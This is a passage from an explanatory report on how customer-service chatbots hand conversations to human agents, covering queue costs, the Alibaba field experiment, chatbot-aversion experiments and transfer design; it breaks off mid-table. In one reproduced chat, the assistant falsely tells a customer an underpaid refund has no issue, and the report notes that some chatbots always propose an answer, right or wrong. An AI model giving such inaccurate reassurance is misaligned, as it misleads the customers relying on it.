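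In one simulation by Montanari and colleagues, the chatbot could solve 82 per cent of one type of request, with a penalty of 2.3, and 25 per cent of another, with a penalty of 0.9. Their theorem sets *V* to the square root of the number of requests, which is 100 for 10,000 requests. At the true success rates, the chatbot would start on the first type when 54 similar requests were waiting and on the second when 445 were. Few customers would tolerate such queues, but the model allows them because it penalises only the backlog left at the end, not the waiting along the way. Montanari and colleagues prove that the queues are stable if there is some spare capacity, but only in the sense that the backlog grows more slowly than the number of requests.

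The model is more useful for what it shows about learning. Montanari and colleagues rate the chatbot somewhat above its record so far, whereas Saketos and colleagues use a deliberately low estimate. Optimism works in Montanari and colleagues' system because letting the chatbot try shows whether it succeeds.

A retailer usually can't tell whether the assistant succeeded in a conversation that ended without a handoff. If the retailer counted every such conversation as a success, the optimistic method's estimate of the assistant's success rate would be highest where customers had given up.

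### What staff and callbacks change

The retailer can also shorten the queue by adding agents. At a handover rate of 23 per cent, a 41st agent would cut the average wait from 4 minutes and 17 seconds to 2 minutes and 9 seconds. This would save customers a total of about eight hours of waiting every hour, worth $49 at 10 cents a minute. An agent handling six conversations an hour at $8 each costs $48 an hour, so the waiting saved would roughly cover the cost of the first extra agent. A second would save only another $21 worth of waiting an hour. It would take 45 agents to bring the average wait back to 19 seconds.

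The calculation reverses when an assistant takes over some of the work, because the firm can use the freed time to serve the remaining customers better instead of cutting staff. Dada and colleagues give a numerical example in which customers choose between a chatbot and human gatekeepers, and experts handle the transfers.

| Design | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Three gatekeepers who transfer after one failed attempt, no chatbot | 1.70 |
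| The same, with a chatbot | 2.40 |
| Three gatekeepers who never transfer, with a chatbot | 2.70 |
| Two gatekeepers who never transfer, with a chatbot | 2.82 |

When the chatbot takes part of the load, the gatekeepers have time to finish the work they start, and this better service attracts more customers. Keeping all three gatekeepers earns only about 4 per cent less than the highest possible profit, but the most profitable design cuts one of their jobs.

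The result depends on training costs and wages. The best design had no human gatekeepers when chatbots were cheap to train and wages were at the middle or upper level. It had seven gatekeepers and no chatbot when training was expensive and wages were low. The example also assumes that experts always solve the problem and that the firm doesn't have to consider how many experts there are.

An assistant can also make a wait less wasteful. In the system designed by Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, customers join the human queue as soon as they ask a question and keep moving up while the virtual agent tries to answer it. If it fails, they have lost no time. Oshrat and colleagues prove that the combined service can take on more customers and still have shorter waits, as long as the number of customers grows by a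 factor of no more than

*s* / (*βs_β*)

where *s* is the average time a person needs for a question, *β* is the share of questions the virtual agent can't answer, and *s_β* is the average time a person needs for those. Suppose the average question takes ten minutes, the virtual agent can't answer 60 per cent of them, and those take twelve minutes each. The service can then handle up to 10/7.2 = 1.39 times as many customers. The hard questions that remain take longer, so this is less than a firm would expect from an assistant that removes 40 per cent of the questions.

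Oshrat and colleagues also tried the idea with 20 people who asked for help while playing a computer-repair game. One operator served 18 customers with help from virtual agents and 11 without it. The average wait for the operator was about the same in both cases, but with virtual agents customers got their answers in 44 per cent less time and were more satisfied. Only one customer in each session was real and the others were simulated, so this is early evidence.

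Callbacks add no capacity, so they help only when a quieter period follows soon. If agents can handle 240 customers an hour, and 260 need a person in one hour and 200 in the next, the agents can use spare time in the first half of the second hour to call back the 20 they couldn't reach. If every hour brings 260, the backlog grows by 20 an hour and the agents can't keep up with the callbacks they promised.

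A callback can also lower the cost of waiting, because the customer can do other things in the meantime. If that cuts the cost of a minute from 10 cents to 2, the retailer's threshold at a handover rate of 23 per cent is 0.63 instead of 0.35. The assistant can then offer a human agent to many customers it would otherwise have kept. But a callback ends the live conversation, and the offer is worth little if the organisation cancels unanswered callbacks at the end of the day, as the US Social Security Administration does.

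### Is it fair to make a person harder to reach?

Under any of these rules, two customers with the same problem can be treated differently because one of them wrote at a busy time. The best defence of this is that the other people in the queue also have a claim on the agents. When the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.66, a customer whose chance of a right answer is 68 per cent stays with the assistant. Keeping her there costs an average of $12.80, compared with $12 for a handover, but it spares the others in the queue about a quarter of an hour of waiting. Most people would probably accept that rule if they didn't know which customer they would be.

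Large cuts are harder to defend. At a handover rate of 23 per cent, the calculation favours leaving a customer with the assistant when she has a 40 per cent chance of a right answer. Her expected cost rises from $12 to $24, while about 230 other customers each wait 35 seconds less. The benefit outweighs her loss only when we add up delays that nobody would complain about and compare the total with one person's likely loss of her refund.

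The firm also controls the shadow price, since it decides how many people to employ. If it hires too few, the shadow price rises, the threshold falls, and the assistant hands off fewer conversations, so the wait looks acceptable again. But customers get more wrong answers, which are much harder to see than a queue. Customers who can only write in the evening, or who all have the same urgent problem after a storm, would get more of these wrong answers than others.

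The limit Wang and Rachev place on risk is a partial answer. The retailer could, for instance, let the threshold move only between 0.6 and 0.7. Once it reaches 0.6, the retailer would have to add staff or let the queue grow. Reports of danger should be exempt from the adjustment. Recording how often the threshold reaches 0.6, and at what times of day, would also help, because reaching it every evening is a sign of too few staff.

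Customers can make part of this decision themselves. If an assistant keeps a conversation because of the queue, it could say so, give the expected wait and let the customer choose between waiting, a callback and another attempt by the assistant. The retailer's figure of 10 cents a minute is an average across customers, but someone with a €50 refund at stake may gladly wait ten minutes, while someone who only wants a delivery date probably won't.

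## Does a human takeover rescue a conversation that has gone wrong?

A field experiment at Alibaba casts doubt on the assumption, used in the cost calculation so far, that human agents are equally likely to be right whenever they take over. When workers took over because a problem was beyond the assistant, customers were as satisfied as if a person had served them throughout. Customers were much less satisfied, and came back more often, when workers took over because software had detected frustration. It is hard to tell how much of that damage an earlier handover would have prevented.

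### How Alibaba ran the experiment

One of the chats that Wang and colleagues reproduce resembles the boots dispute. A customer had paid 653 yuan for an order but received a refund of only 598. The assistant replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue with it. A worker took over in the fourth round of messages, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

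To measure the assistant's effects, Alibaba randomly selected 647 of Taobao's customer service workers and used their employee IDs to assign 302 to work with the assistant and 345 to work without it. For the first two weeks of August 2024, everyone handled all their chats themselves. From 15 to 31 August, the 302 workers supervised the assistant in standardised chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 continued as before. The data cover 680,676 chats.

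Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two periods. This removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of anything that affected everyone on the same day, such as a sale.

### What the random assignment shows

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.2% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Suitable for the assistant (5.8% of chats) | −16.8% | No clear change | −0.412 |
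| Handled only by people (94.2% of chats) | −1.8% | No clear change | +0.091 |

The following results are the experiment's most reliable, because the assistant was assigned to workers at random. It made standardised chats faster but lowered their ratings. It may also have left a few more problems unsolved, since repeat contact in these chats rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. That rise could be due to chance, but when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, it was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

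Ratings also rose in chats that the assistant took no part in. Workers with access to the assistant switched away from these chats less often and spent six fewer seconds away from each one, a small change given the average of 213 seconds. They were handling as many chats at once as before, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the assistant freed some of their attention. Pay may also have contributed. According to the paper, workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, but their pay for chats suitable for the assistant depended only on volume.

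There were about 16 untouched chats for every one that suited the assistant, so the small gain outweighed the larger loss. The average rating across all chats rose by an estimated 0.055 points, which could be chance. A shop that looked only at its average rating wouldn't notice that customers who got the assistant were less satisfied.

### Which takeovers worked?

The random assignment tests the assistant and its supervisors together. To study takeovers, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the assistant's chats by how they ended. They paired each one with a chat that a worker without the assistant had handled from start to finish. The pairs matched on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

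| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 4,879 (44.1%) | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional handover | 954 (8.6%) | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 (12.3%) | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No handover | 3,874 (35.0%) | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

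The paper's percentages for duration are approximations that become inaccurate for large changes. An exact conversion shows that emotional handovers took about 50 per cent longer than the matched chats, and that chats without a handover were about 48 per cent shorter.

Technical handovers are the clearest success. They took about a fifth longer, but customers came back no more often than those served by a person throughout, and their ratings were almost the same. In emotional handovers, customers waited longer and got a worse result.

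Ratings for chats without a handover fell almost as far as those after emotional handovers, even though the assistant finished these chats quickly and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the way the assistant communicated. Weighting each group's change by its share of the chats gives an average fall of 0.45, close to the 0.412 from the random assignment. About two thirds of that fall comes from chats that nobody took over, which the firm would have counted as contained. Failed rescues therefore accounted for less of the dissatisfaction than these chats did.

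This also makes the low ratings after emotional handovers harder to interpret. They were 0.07 points lower than the ratings for chats the assistant finished alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Customers may have been marking down the assistant rather than the worker who replaced it.

Repeat contact is better evidence than ratings, because Alibaba recorded it for every chat, while customers rated only 17 per cent. Repeat contact rose by 6 points after emotional handovers and fell by 3.2 points when workers stepped in unprompted. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the gap between these two groups is too large to be chance, though the gap in their ratings could be.

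### Did workers make less effort?

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to grade the messages workers sent after taking over. Its grades agreed with those of human checkers more than 90 per cent of the time.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply time | 20.0 sec | 21.0 sec | 18.7 sec |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
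| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats where the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

After emotional handovers, workers sent about one fewer message, asked less, offered weaker solutions and were less likely to take the initiative. They showed as much empathy as in the other groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was learned helplessness, or giving up because effort seems pointless. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

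Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference in reply time between technical and emotional handovers is within the margin of error. The worker's share of the chat depends on how long the assistant talked before the handover. Workers handled about five rounds after either kind of handover. Dividing their average number of rounds by their average share suggests that the assistant had handled about seven rounds before an emotional handover and about three before a technical one, so most of the difference in share comes from workers joining emotional chats later.

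The drop in initiative is harder to dismiss, but it could have other causes. The figures are plain averages over different mixes of problems. Payments accounted for 58 per cent of the emotional handovers and 41 per cent of the technical ones. After seven rounds, workers may also have had fewer questions left to ask, or the customer may have stopped cooperating. The researchers measured what workers wrote, not what they believed about their chances. Repeatedly taking over from a failing assistant may itself be tiring.

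Workers who stepped in unprompted put in about as much effort as those who took technical handovers. Both kinds of takeover came early, while customers were only moderately annoyed. Wang and colleagues therefore think the timing of a takeover affected effort more than whether the software or the worker started it.

This assistant, which Alibaba developed in May 2024, is now old. It followed decision trees with set replies, and the firm considered it suitable for less than a tenth of chats. A current assistant could probably solve many of the problems that led to the technical handovers. The problems it still passed on would be harder, so human agents might do less well than Taobao's workers did. Newer software might also detect frustration sooner.

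### When a fast reply looks like another bot

A human agent can respond promptly and still fail to convince the customer that the bot has gone. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied a meal-subscription company that passed customers to a human agent when its chatbot failed to help them. Over a year, the company gave 138 agents access to software that suggested replies. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that, across more than 250,000 conversations, agents with the software replied 22 per cent faster and wrote more empathetic and more informative messages.

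When a chatbot had already failed, the human agent's fast replies made customers suspect that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies helped restore their trust and improve their mood. In the Alibaba experiment, Wang and colleagues treated slower replies as a possible sign that workers had lost interest. After a bot has failed, a customer may instead take a short pause as a sign that a person is reading their message.

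In this experiment, each agent got the software on a random date. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that agents were no more or less likely to receive customers the chatbot had misunderstood after getting the software than before. It is therefore reasonably fair to compare agents with and without the software among those customers. But the chatbot's failures weren't random, so the customers it misunderstood may have differed from the rest in other ways. The software also changed both what agents wrote and how fast they wrote it, which makes the effect of speed harder to isolate.

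Agents copied slightly fewer of the suggested replies after the chatbot had misunderstood a customer. They may have trusted the software less, or realised that the customer was tired of automated messages. The data couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The appendices include proposals to delay the suggestions in these cases, or to tell the customer that a person is replying and that AI only offers suggestions.

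The second idea seems better, because a deliberate delay makes customers wait for the sake of appearances. Human agents can also show that they understand the problem. In the boots dispute, the agent began with "The marks in our record aren't on your boots." That sentence would be convincing even if it arrived within seconds, whereas "I'm sorry for the inconvenience" might not be.

The meal company's results also suggest that a conversation with an unhappy customer can still be rescued. The software improved customers' moods most in conversations that started badly, and the researchers found that this wasn't just because those moods had more room to improve. Repeat complaints were an exception. In one case, a customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of problems at a new warehouse. The agent could explain this and offer credit, but the customer replied that it was "not a solution".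 A handover at any point would have failed too, because the agent couldn't fix the warehouse's problems.

### What a voice assistant changed

The Alibaba experiment compares an assistant with people, but many telephone customers would otherwise get a recorded menu, which is easier to improve on. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a large telecommunications company that replaced its menu with a voice assistant. Calls took longer, but complaints fell. The drop for simple requests occurred among both new and experienced users, while customers with complex requests complained less after learning from earlier calls with the assistant.

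The researchers had expected the assistant to make it easier to reach a person, but their 2020 analysis found no significant rise in demand for human agents. Their published 2023 version found a temporary rise in demand and a lasting fall in complaints.

When the assistant failed to recognise what callers said, both requests for a person and complaints increased. This suggests that human agents didn't fully make up for the failure, but the callers who complained may not be the ones who reached a person. A poor line could also cause trouble for both the assistant and the human agent. Still, a recognition failure is a useful sign for a handover because the system can detect it in the first few seconds, long before the caller is angry. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) also supports acting quickly, since it lists faster access to a live agent after a chatbot failure among the cheaper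 improvements a firm can make.

### Would an earlier handover have helped?

The answer affects how many attempts an assistant should make. In the discount code example, the best plan was to hand over after two failures, because a handover always cost $12. That figure included a 10 per cent chance of a $40 mistake by the human agent. If the second failure annoys the customer so much that the human agent's error rate rises to 25 per cent, a handover at that point costs $18, and the expected cost of making two attempts rises from $7.00 to $9.40. Handing over after one failure has an expected cost of $8.20, so it becomes the better plan.

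The plan changes if the second failure raises the human error rate by more than 7.5 percentage points. The 6-point rise in repeat contact after Alibaba's emotional handovers is close to that threshold, but the retailer can't use it directly in the formula because repeat contact isn't the same as an error, and the rise may not come from the delay.

The main difficulty is that Wang and colleagues matched chats on the customer's mood in the first message, before anything had gone wrong. Suppose one customer in ten has a problem nobody can solve and gives a rating of 1 whoever answers, while everyone else gives a 4. The two groups' first messages look the same. If the software later flags only the customers with unsolvable problems, their average rating is 1, while the matched customers average 3.7. The handover appears to have lowered ratings by 2.7 points even though it harmed nobody.

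The workers who stepped in unprompted may also look more effective than they were, because they chose which chats to take over and may have chosen those they knew how to fix. Alibaba didn't record whether these takeovers were for technical or emotional reasons, although the researchers saw both kinds when they read the chats.

Early handovers can look better even if nobody chooses the easy cases to hand over early. Suppose 100 customers show an early sign of trouble, and the assistant would solve 40 of their problems if it carried on. Human agents can solve 90 per cent of those 40 and 60 per cent of the other 60, no matter when they take over.

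| Policy | Solved by the assistant | Solved by human agents | Success rate of handovers | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over at the first sign | 0 | 72 of 100 | 72% | 72 |
| Let the assistant try first | 40 | 36 of 60 | 60% | 76 |

Waiting to hand over conversations solved more problems and used less of the human agents' time than acting early. The early handovers had a higher success rate only because they included problems the assistant would have solved, so a manager who compared only the handovers would wrongly conclude that acting early was better.

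Delay may still do harm. Customers lose patience and have to repeat themselves, and workers in the Alibaba experiment took less initiative after late takeovers. The experiment gives companies good reason to test earlier handovers, but it can't show how much they would help.

### How a firm could test it

The random test for borderline conversations could also settle this question if it starts at the first sign of trouble, such as a failed fix or a mildly annoyed message. Half the customers who show the sign would go to a human agent at once, and the assistant would keep the other half until the firm's usual rule required a handover. The firm should then compare everyone in the two groups, including customers whose problems the assistant later solved, because leaving them out would repeat the error in the table.

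Repeat contact within seven days would be a better main measure than ratings, since most customers don't leave a rating. The firm should also check a sample of cases to see whether the problem was solved.

A useful test may need many conversations. In the Alibaba data, customers came back after 43 per cent of chats. A firm would need about 4,300 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point change in that rate at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 1,100 in each to detect a 6-point change. Alibaba, with some 38,000 service workers, could reach either number quickly, but a small retailer might need months.

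The two groups also share a queue. If the early group takes up more of the human agents' time, customers in the other group will wait longer when they need a person, which makes early handovers look better than they are. The firm could reduce this problem by randomly assigning each half-day to one rule or the other and counting every customer's wait, using enough half-days to even out busy and quiet periods.

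A second randomized test could check the explanation based on workers' effort. In late handovers, half the human agents, chosen at random, would see a label saying the customer is frustrated, and the rest would see only the problem and what the assistant had tried. If the label makes agents less proactive, the firm can change what it shows them. If it makes no difference, the state of the conversation is more likely to be the cause of the lost effort, and the firm would have more reason to hand over earlier.

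## What frustrates customers about chatbots and transfers?

Customers avoid chatbots largely because a chatbot may fail and leave them to start waiting again. In experiments, people accepted a longer average wait to avoid that risk, even when they weren't told that one option represented a machine. They showed a dislike of AI itself only under some conditions.

### A sure wait or an immediate attempt

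Evgeny Kagan, Maqbool Dada and Brett Hathaway ran three online experiments for *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*. Participants chose between a human agent and a chatbot. If they chose the human agent, they would typically wait in line for 20 seconds and then get 20 seconds of service that always worked. If they chose the chatbot, 20 seconds of service would begin at once but might fail. If it failed, they would wait in line for 20 seconds and then spend another 20 with a human agent.

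The human agent takes 40 seconds in total. A chatbot that succeeds half the time takes 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds on average, so someone who cares only about average time should have no preference between the two. In some choices the researchers varied the success rate from 25 to 75 per cent, and in others they varied the length of the chatbot's service or the wait after a failure. Each participant made 33 choices, in three sets of 11. Some participants faced times twice as long.

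Participants all received a fixed payment, but first they had to experience three of their own choices, drawn at random, in real time, so a slower choice meant a longer wait. The researchers recruited 771 people for the first experiment and analysed the choices of the 597 who passed their checks.

### Transfers, uncertainty or algorithms?

Someone might avoid the chatbot because they dislike transfers, algorithms, or not knowing how long the service will take. The first experiment separated these reasons by giving different people different versions of the choice.

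| Version | Can the first server fail? | Does the participant know it is a chatbot? | Dislikes that could play a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stages, no labels | No, there are always two services | No | Transfers |
| Chance of failure, no labels | Yes | No | Transfers, uncertainty |
| Chance of failure, labels | Yes | Yes | Transfers, uncertainty, algorithms |

In the version with fixed stages, participants knew how long each option would take. Someone minimising time would have picked the two-service option in 5.5 of every 11 choices. Participants picked it in 4.5 when times were short and 4.3 when times were long, which the researchers attribute to an aversion to transfers. Some of the gap may reflect a dislike of effort, because in two of the three sets of short choices, the two-service option required more time pressing keys and less time waiting, even when the total times were equal.

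People avoided the two-service option more when it carried a chance of failure, even though the average times stayed the same. Kagan and colleagues call the combined dislike of two services and of possible failure "gatekeeper aversion", a reluctance to start with a server who may have to pass you on.

Telling participants that the first server was a chatbot had no detectable effect when times were short, and a small, barely statistically significant effect when times were long.

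Participants in two preliminary tests also showed no general dislike of machines. In one, people tried a chatbot and a human agent for 20 seconds each, and 56 of 113 chose the human for another 40 seconds. In the other, the chatbot and the human each had a 50 per cent chance of failing and passing the participant on, and 49 of 100 people chose the human.

These "human agents" were only pictures and text on a screen. In the third experiment, research assistants played the human agents in a live chat, and the chatbot's share of choices fell by 7 percentage points, so labels alone may understate how much people prefer a person. In another version, participants had to hold down a button while the human agent served them, and the chatbot's share fell by 10 points. That result is harder to interpret because people who saw the two tasks without labels were about equally likely to say each felt like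 dealing with a person.

### One choice in minutes

If each stage took four minutes instead of 20 seconds, going straight to a human agent would take eight minutes. Starting with an assistant that solves 60 per cent of problems would take 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.2 minutes on average, 48 seconds less. Most people would still choose the human agent, if they weigh minutes the way the participants weighed seconds.

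Kagan and colleagues estimated those weights from the choices in which participants knew about the chatbot. Time with the chatbot bothered people about as much as time with a human agent, and time in line about 0.8 times as much. Any time spent after the chatbot had failed counted 1.23 times as much as usual. The human agent therefore feels like 4 × 0.8 + 4 = 7.2 minutes, and the assistant feels like

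4 + (1 − *p*) × 1.23 × 7.2

minutes, where *p* is its chance of success.

| Assistant's success rate | Average time | How long it feels | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.8 min | 9.3 min | Human agent |
| 50% | 8.0 min | 8.4 min | Human agent |
| 60% | 7.2 min | 7.5 min | Human agent |
| 64% | 6.9 min | 7.2 min | Either |
| 75% | 6.0 min | 6.2 min | Assistant |

The assistant saves time on average once it solves more than half the problems, but people don't prefer it until it solves about 64 per cent. Just below that point, they give up more than a minute on average to avoid a possible transfer. A little over half of the gap between the two thresholds arises because people give time more weight after the assistant fails. The rest arises because people mind waiting in line less than being served, and only those who choose the human agent are certain to wait in line.

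The real figure may be higher than 64 per cent. When times doubled, participants chose the chatbot less often, by 4.4 percentage points on average, and four minutes is far longer than any time they faced. They also didn't have a problem of their own that they would have to explain twice.

This is a reason for the retailer in the earlier examples to decide early whether to transfer a customer. If the assistant is unlikely to solve her request, sending her to a human agent after her first message spares her the failed attempt and a transfer that feels longer than it is.

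### Waits, candour and a shorter line

The second experiment tested two inexpensive remedies. One was to show participants the average total time for each option, so they didn't have to combine the probabilities and waits themselves. This made little difference when times were short, but raised the chatbot's share by up to 20 percentage points when they were long. In the fitted model, showing the averages lowers the weight on time after a failure from 1.23 to 1.15, so the assistant in the four-minute example would need to solve about 61 per cent of problems instead of 64.

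The other remedy was candour, tested by comparing a chatbot that admitted when it had no solution with one that always proposed something, right or wrong. With short times, the candid chatbot's share was 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the choices where it saved time. With long times, candour had no clear effect. Candour probably matters more in practice, because a wrong suggestion did little harm in the experiment, whereas a real customer may act on it or argue with it. It also takes a firm little extra work, since an assistant that has to hand over when it is unsure already needs to recognise when it has no good answer.

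The researchers included the third remedy, faster access to a person after a failure, when they calculated staffing costs. They used the fitted model to predict how many customers would choose each option, then worked out how much human capacity the firm would need to keep the waits it had promised. They set the wait for customers whom the chatbot had failed 10 per cent shorter than for those who had gone straight to the human line.

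That priority alone cut staffing costs by a maximum of 11.5 to 14.7 per cent, depending on how often the chatbot succeeded. Combining it with candour and average waits saved up to 19.7 per cent. The saving was largest when the chatbot succeeded half the time and waits were moderate. When the line is very short, almost everyone goes straight to a person, and when it is very long, the chatbot is attractive even without these measures.

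A firm shouldn't budget for the full 19.7 per cent saving. The model covers waits of up to 200 seconds, but participants faced at most 80. The savings also come entirely from customers who choose to switch to the chatbot, so a firm that already makes everyone start with its assistant wouldn't get them. And because the model holds the average wait constant, priority for one group means a longer wait for the other.

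The journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, puts more weight on planning. A firm that doesn't anticipate the aversion will misjudge how many customers use its chatbot, and may invest too much in the technology or hire the wrong number of people.

In the design by Oshrat and colleagues, customers keep their place in the human queue while the virtual agent tries to help them. This goes further than a 10 per cent priority, but customers are still transferred if the virtual agent fails.

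### Why customers prefer warm transfers

In *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan asked 202 people in the United States to imagine calling about their WiFi or phone plan and reaching an agent who couldn't solve the problem. They could choose a cold transfer or a warm one, in which the agent would stay on the call to introduce them and explain the problem. About 72 per cent chose the warm transfer.

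| | Have experienced one | Satisfaction, those who have | Expected satisfaction, those who haven't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold transfer | 90% | 2.54 out of 5 | 2.45 out of 5 |
| Warm transfer | 69% | 3.94 out of 5 | 3.47 out of 5 |

People who had had a warm transfer remembered liking it more than people who had never had one expected to. Warm transfers therefore don't seem to disappoint customers, although customers may mainly remember the ones that ended well.

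Dada and colleagues say customers prefer warm transfers even when they have to wait longer. But the questions printed with the earlier version of their paper don't include waiting times, so we can't tell from them how many extra minutes customers would wait for an introduction. The questions also don't separate the introduction from the agent staying on the line and explaining the problem. An assistant can easily supply the explanation by passing on its notes. If customers mainly want to avoid repeating themselves, they would get most of the benefit from good notes that the human agent has read.

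When Dada and colleagues later modelled customers' choices, they assumed that each minute feels 1.25 times as long as usual after a warm transfer and twice as long after a cold one. The warm figure is close to the 1.23 from the experiments, where participants had nothing to repeat. If the cold figure is right, the assistant in the four-minute example would have to solve 78 per cent of problems before customers preferred it. Improving the transfer could therefore win over as many customers as greatly improving the assistant.

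### Anger at humanlike chatbots

Firms often give a chatbot a name and a face to make it more pleasant to deal with. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues found that this backfires with customers who arrive angry. They began with 461,689 chats from a telecommunications company whose chatbot had a cartoon portrait, a name, and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. Among customers who used angry words, those who addressed the chatbot by name more often were less satisfied.

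That evidence is weak by itself. Customers rated only 7.5 per cent of the chats, and an angry person may type a chatbot's name out of sarcasm. The measure of anger also covered the whole chat, so the chatbot's own mistakes may have caused some of the anger.

Four experiments support the finding better, because the researchers decided who saw which chatbot. Angry customers were less satisfied with a humanlike chatbot than with a plain one, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it, apparently because a humanlike chatbot raises expectations and then falls short of them. The harm to the company's reputation did not appear when the chatbot solved the problem or when the researchers lowered expectations beforehand. Crolic and colleagues report that customers who weren't angry slightly preferred the humanlike version.

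In Hadi's *Humanizing Chatbots* (2019), people rated a company 4.12 out of 7 after dealing with an "Automated Customer Service Center" and 3.52 after dealing with "Jamie". *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (American Marketing Association, 2021) cites Slack's chatbot, which introduces itself as "just a bot", as an example of lowering expectations.

Later research points partly the other way. In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues ran three experiments in which an attempt to book a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment failed. People were most inclined to avoid the brand after a plain chatbot failed them, less so after a humanlike one, and least after a person. The humanlike chatbot's failure was less damaging when its style was warm and chatty than when it was businesslike. Both sets of results can be right, because the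 people in these experiments were making ordinary bookings, while Crolic's angry customers were already upset when the chat began.

*The More Realism, the Better?* found that the effect of an AI agent's realistic appearance on customer satisfaction depended on how realistically the agent behaved, but only when it failed to fix a problem.

After a chatbot fails, fewer customers switch to a human agent if the chatbot looks and talks like a person, according to the review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*. A firm that waits for customers to ask for a person could then miss more of the conversations that need one, while its containment rate goes up. A less humanlike chatbot seems safer for complaints, where many customers arrive angry.

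### What customers say and what they do

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Only 27 per cent said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87 per cent called access to a human agent essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. Although 49 per cent said they would have accepted help from a company chatbot if one had been available, just 7 per cent had used one in their latest contact.

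We can't attribute the whole gap between 49 and 7 per cent to reluctance, because the question was about a chatbot the company might have provided, and some of these customers may never have had the chance to use one. These customers were also about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot, which doesn't suggest a general dislike of AI. They may have expected the outside tool to be more capable, or to be on their side.

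Saying that access to a human agent is essential costs nothing, and wanting the option is different from using it. In the survey that included the questions about transfers, Kagan and colleagues asked people which they preferred in everyday customer service and why:

- 54 per cent preferred human agents because they can handle more complicated requests
- 17 per cent preferred chatbots because they are faster to reach
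- 16 per cent preferred human agents because they like dealing with a person
- 12 per cent preferred chatbots because they don't.

Most people therefore based their stated preference on which option they thought would work. This fits the preliminary tests, in which people split evenly when the human agent and the chatbot performed equally well.

Choices that could lose people time are better evidence than survey answers, but participants in these experiments could lose only seconds, and the human agent never failed. Alibaba's customers rated even the quick chats that the assistant finished alone well below those handled by people, so evidently something besides time and transfers also annoys customers.

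### Does the aversion fade as assistants improve?

Much of this evidence comes from poor chatbots. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, Kagan and colleagues found that chatbots had resolved 34 to 42 per cent of people's requests, compared with 79 to 87 per cent for human agents. In the four-minute example, the extra weight on time after a failure makes an assistant that resolves 40 per cent of requests feel about a minute slower, but adds only ten seconds for one that resolves 90 per cent. The researchers expect the aversion to drop substantially once chatbots perform about as well as people.

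The experiments can't confirm this, since no chatbot in them succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time. Customers also remember old failures. If Gartner's 27 per cent describes what people really do, and every unsolved problem counts as a bad experience, 82 per cent of customers would have given up after five contacts with an assistant that solves 60 per cent of problems. With one that solves 90 per cent, 32 per cent would have. Improving an assistant doesn't automatically win back the customers who have already left, so Gartner advises firms to start with the types of problem a chatbot solves reliably and add others later.

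Customers may well try an assistant again after a failed attempt if it quickly admitted that it couldn't help and a human agent continued from its notes. How a firm handles these failures could affect its reputation more than raising the assistant's accuracy by another few percentage points.

Refusals may be the exception. Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that customers who dispute a fee will eventually accept a no from a person but not from a machine. Bain offers no experimental evidence for this, and it expects attitudes to shift over many years if people learn that a human agent gives the same answer. If Bain is right, the customer with the boots would want a person after a refusal, however accurate the assistant was. A firm could test this by randomly assigning customers to receive the same correct refusal from either the assistant or a human agent,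 then comparing how many appeal.

A firm could test whether the wider aversion is fading by letting some customers choose between the assistant and a person at the start, showing them the current wait for a person and the assistant's success rate with their type of problem. It could randomise the order of the two options and repeat the test every few months to see how much longer customers will still wait to avoid the assistant. It should separately analyse customers whose problems the assistant has failed to solve before, because their choices may be the slowest to change.

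## How does handover affect human agents, and how do targets affect handover?

An assistant that keeps the easy conversations leaves human agents with longer and often angrier ones. The agents' workload therefore falls by less than their number of conversations, and a firm that overlooks this may cut too many jobs or set targets nobody can meet. Targets can also distort handovers, because people who lose pay for transferring customers keep more of them than the penalty justifies.

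### Why the average conversation gets longer

Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples receives 1,000 conversations an hour. A person needs 4 minutes for each of the 700 simple ones and 12 minutes for each of the 300 hard ones. The assistant then takes over 650 of the simple conversations and 150 of the hard ones.

| | Simple | Hard | Total work | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
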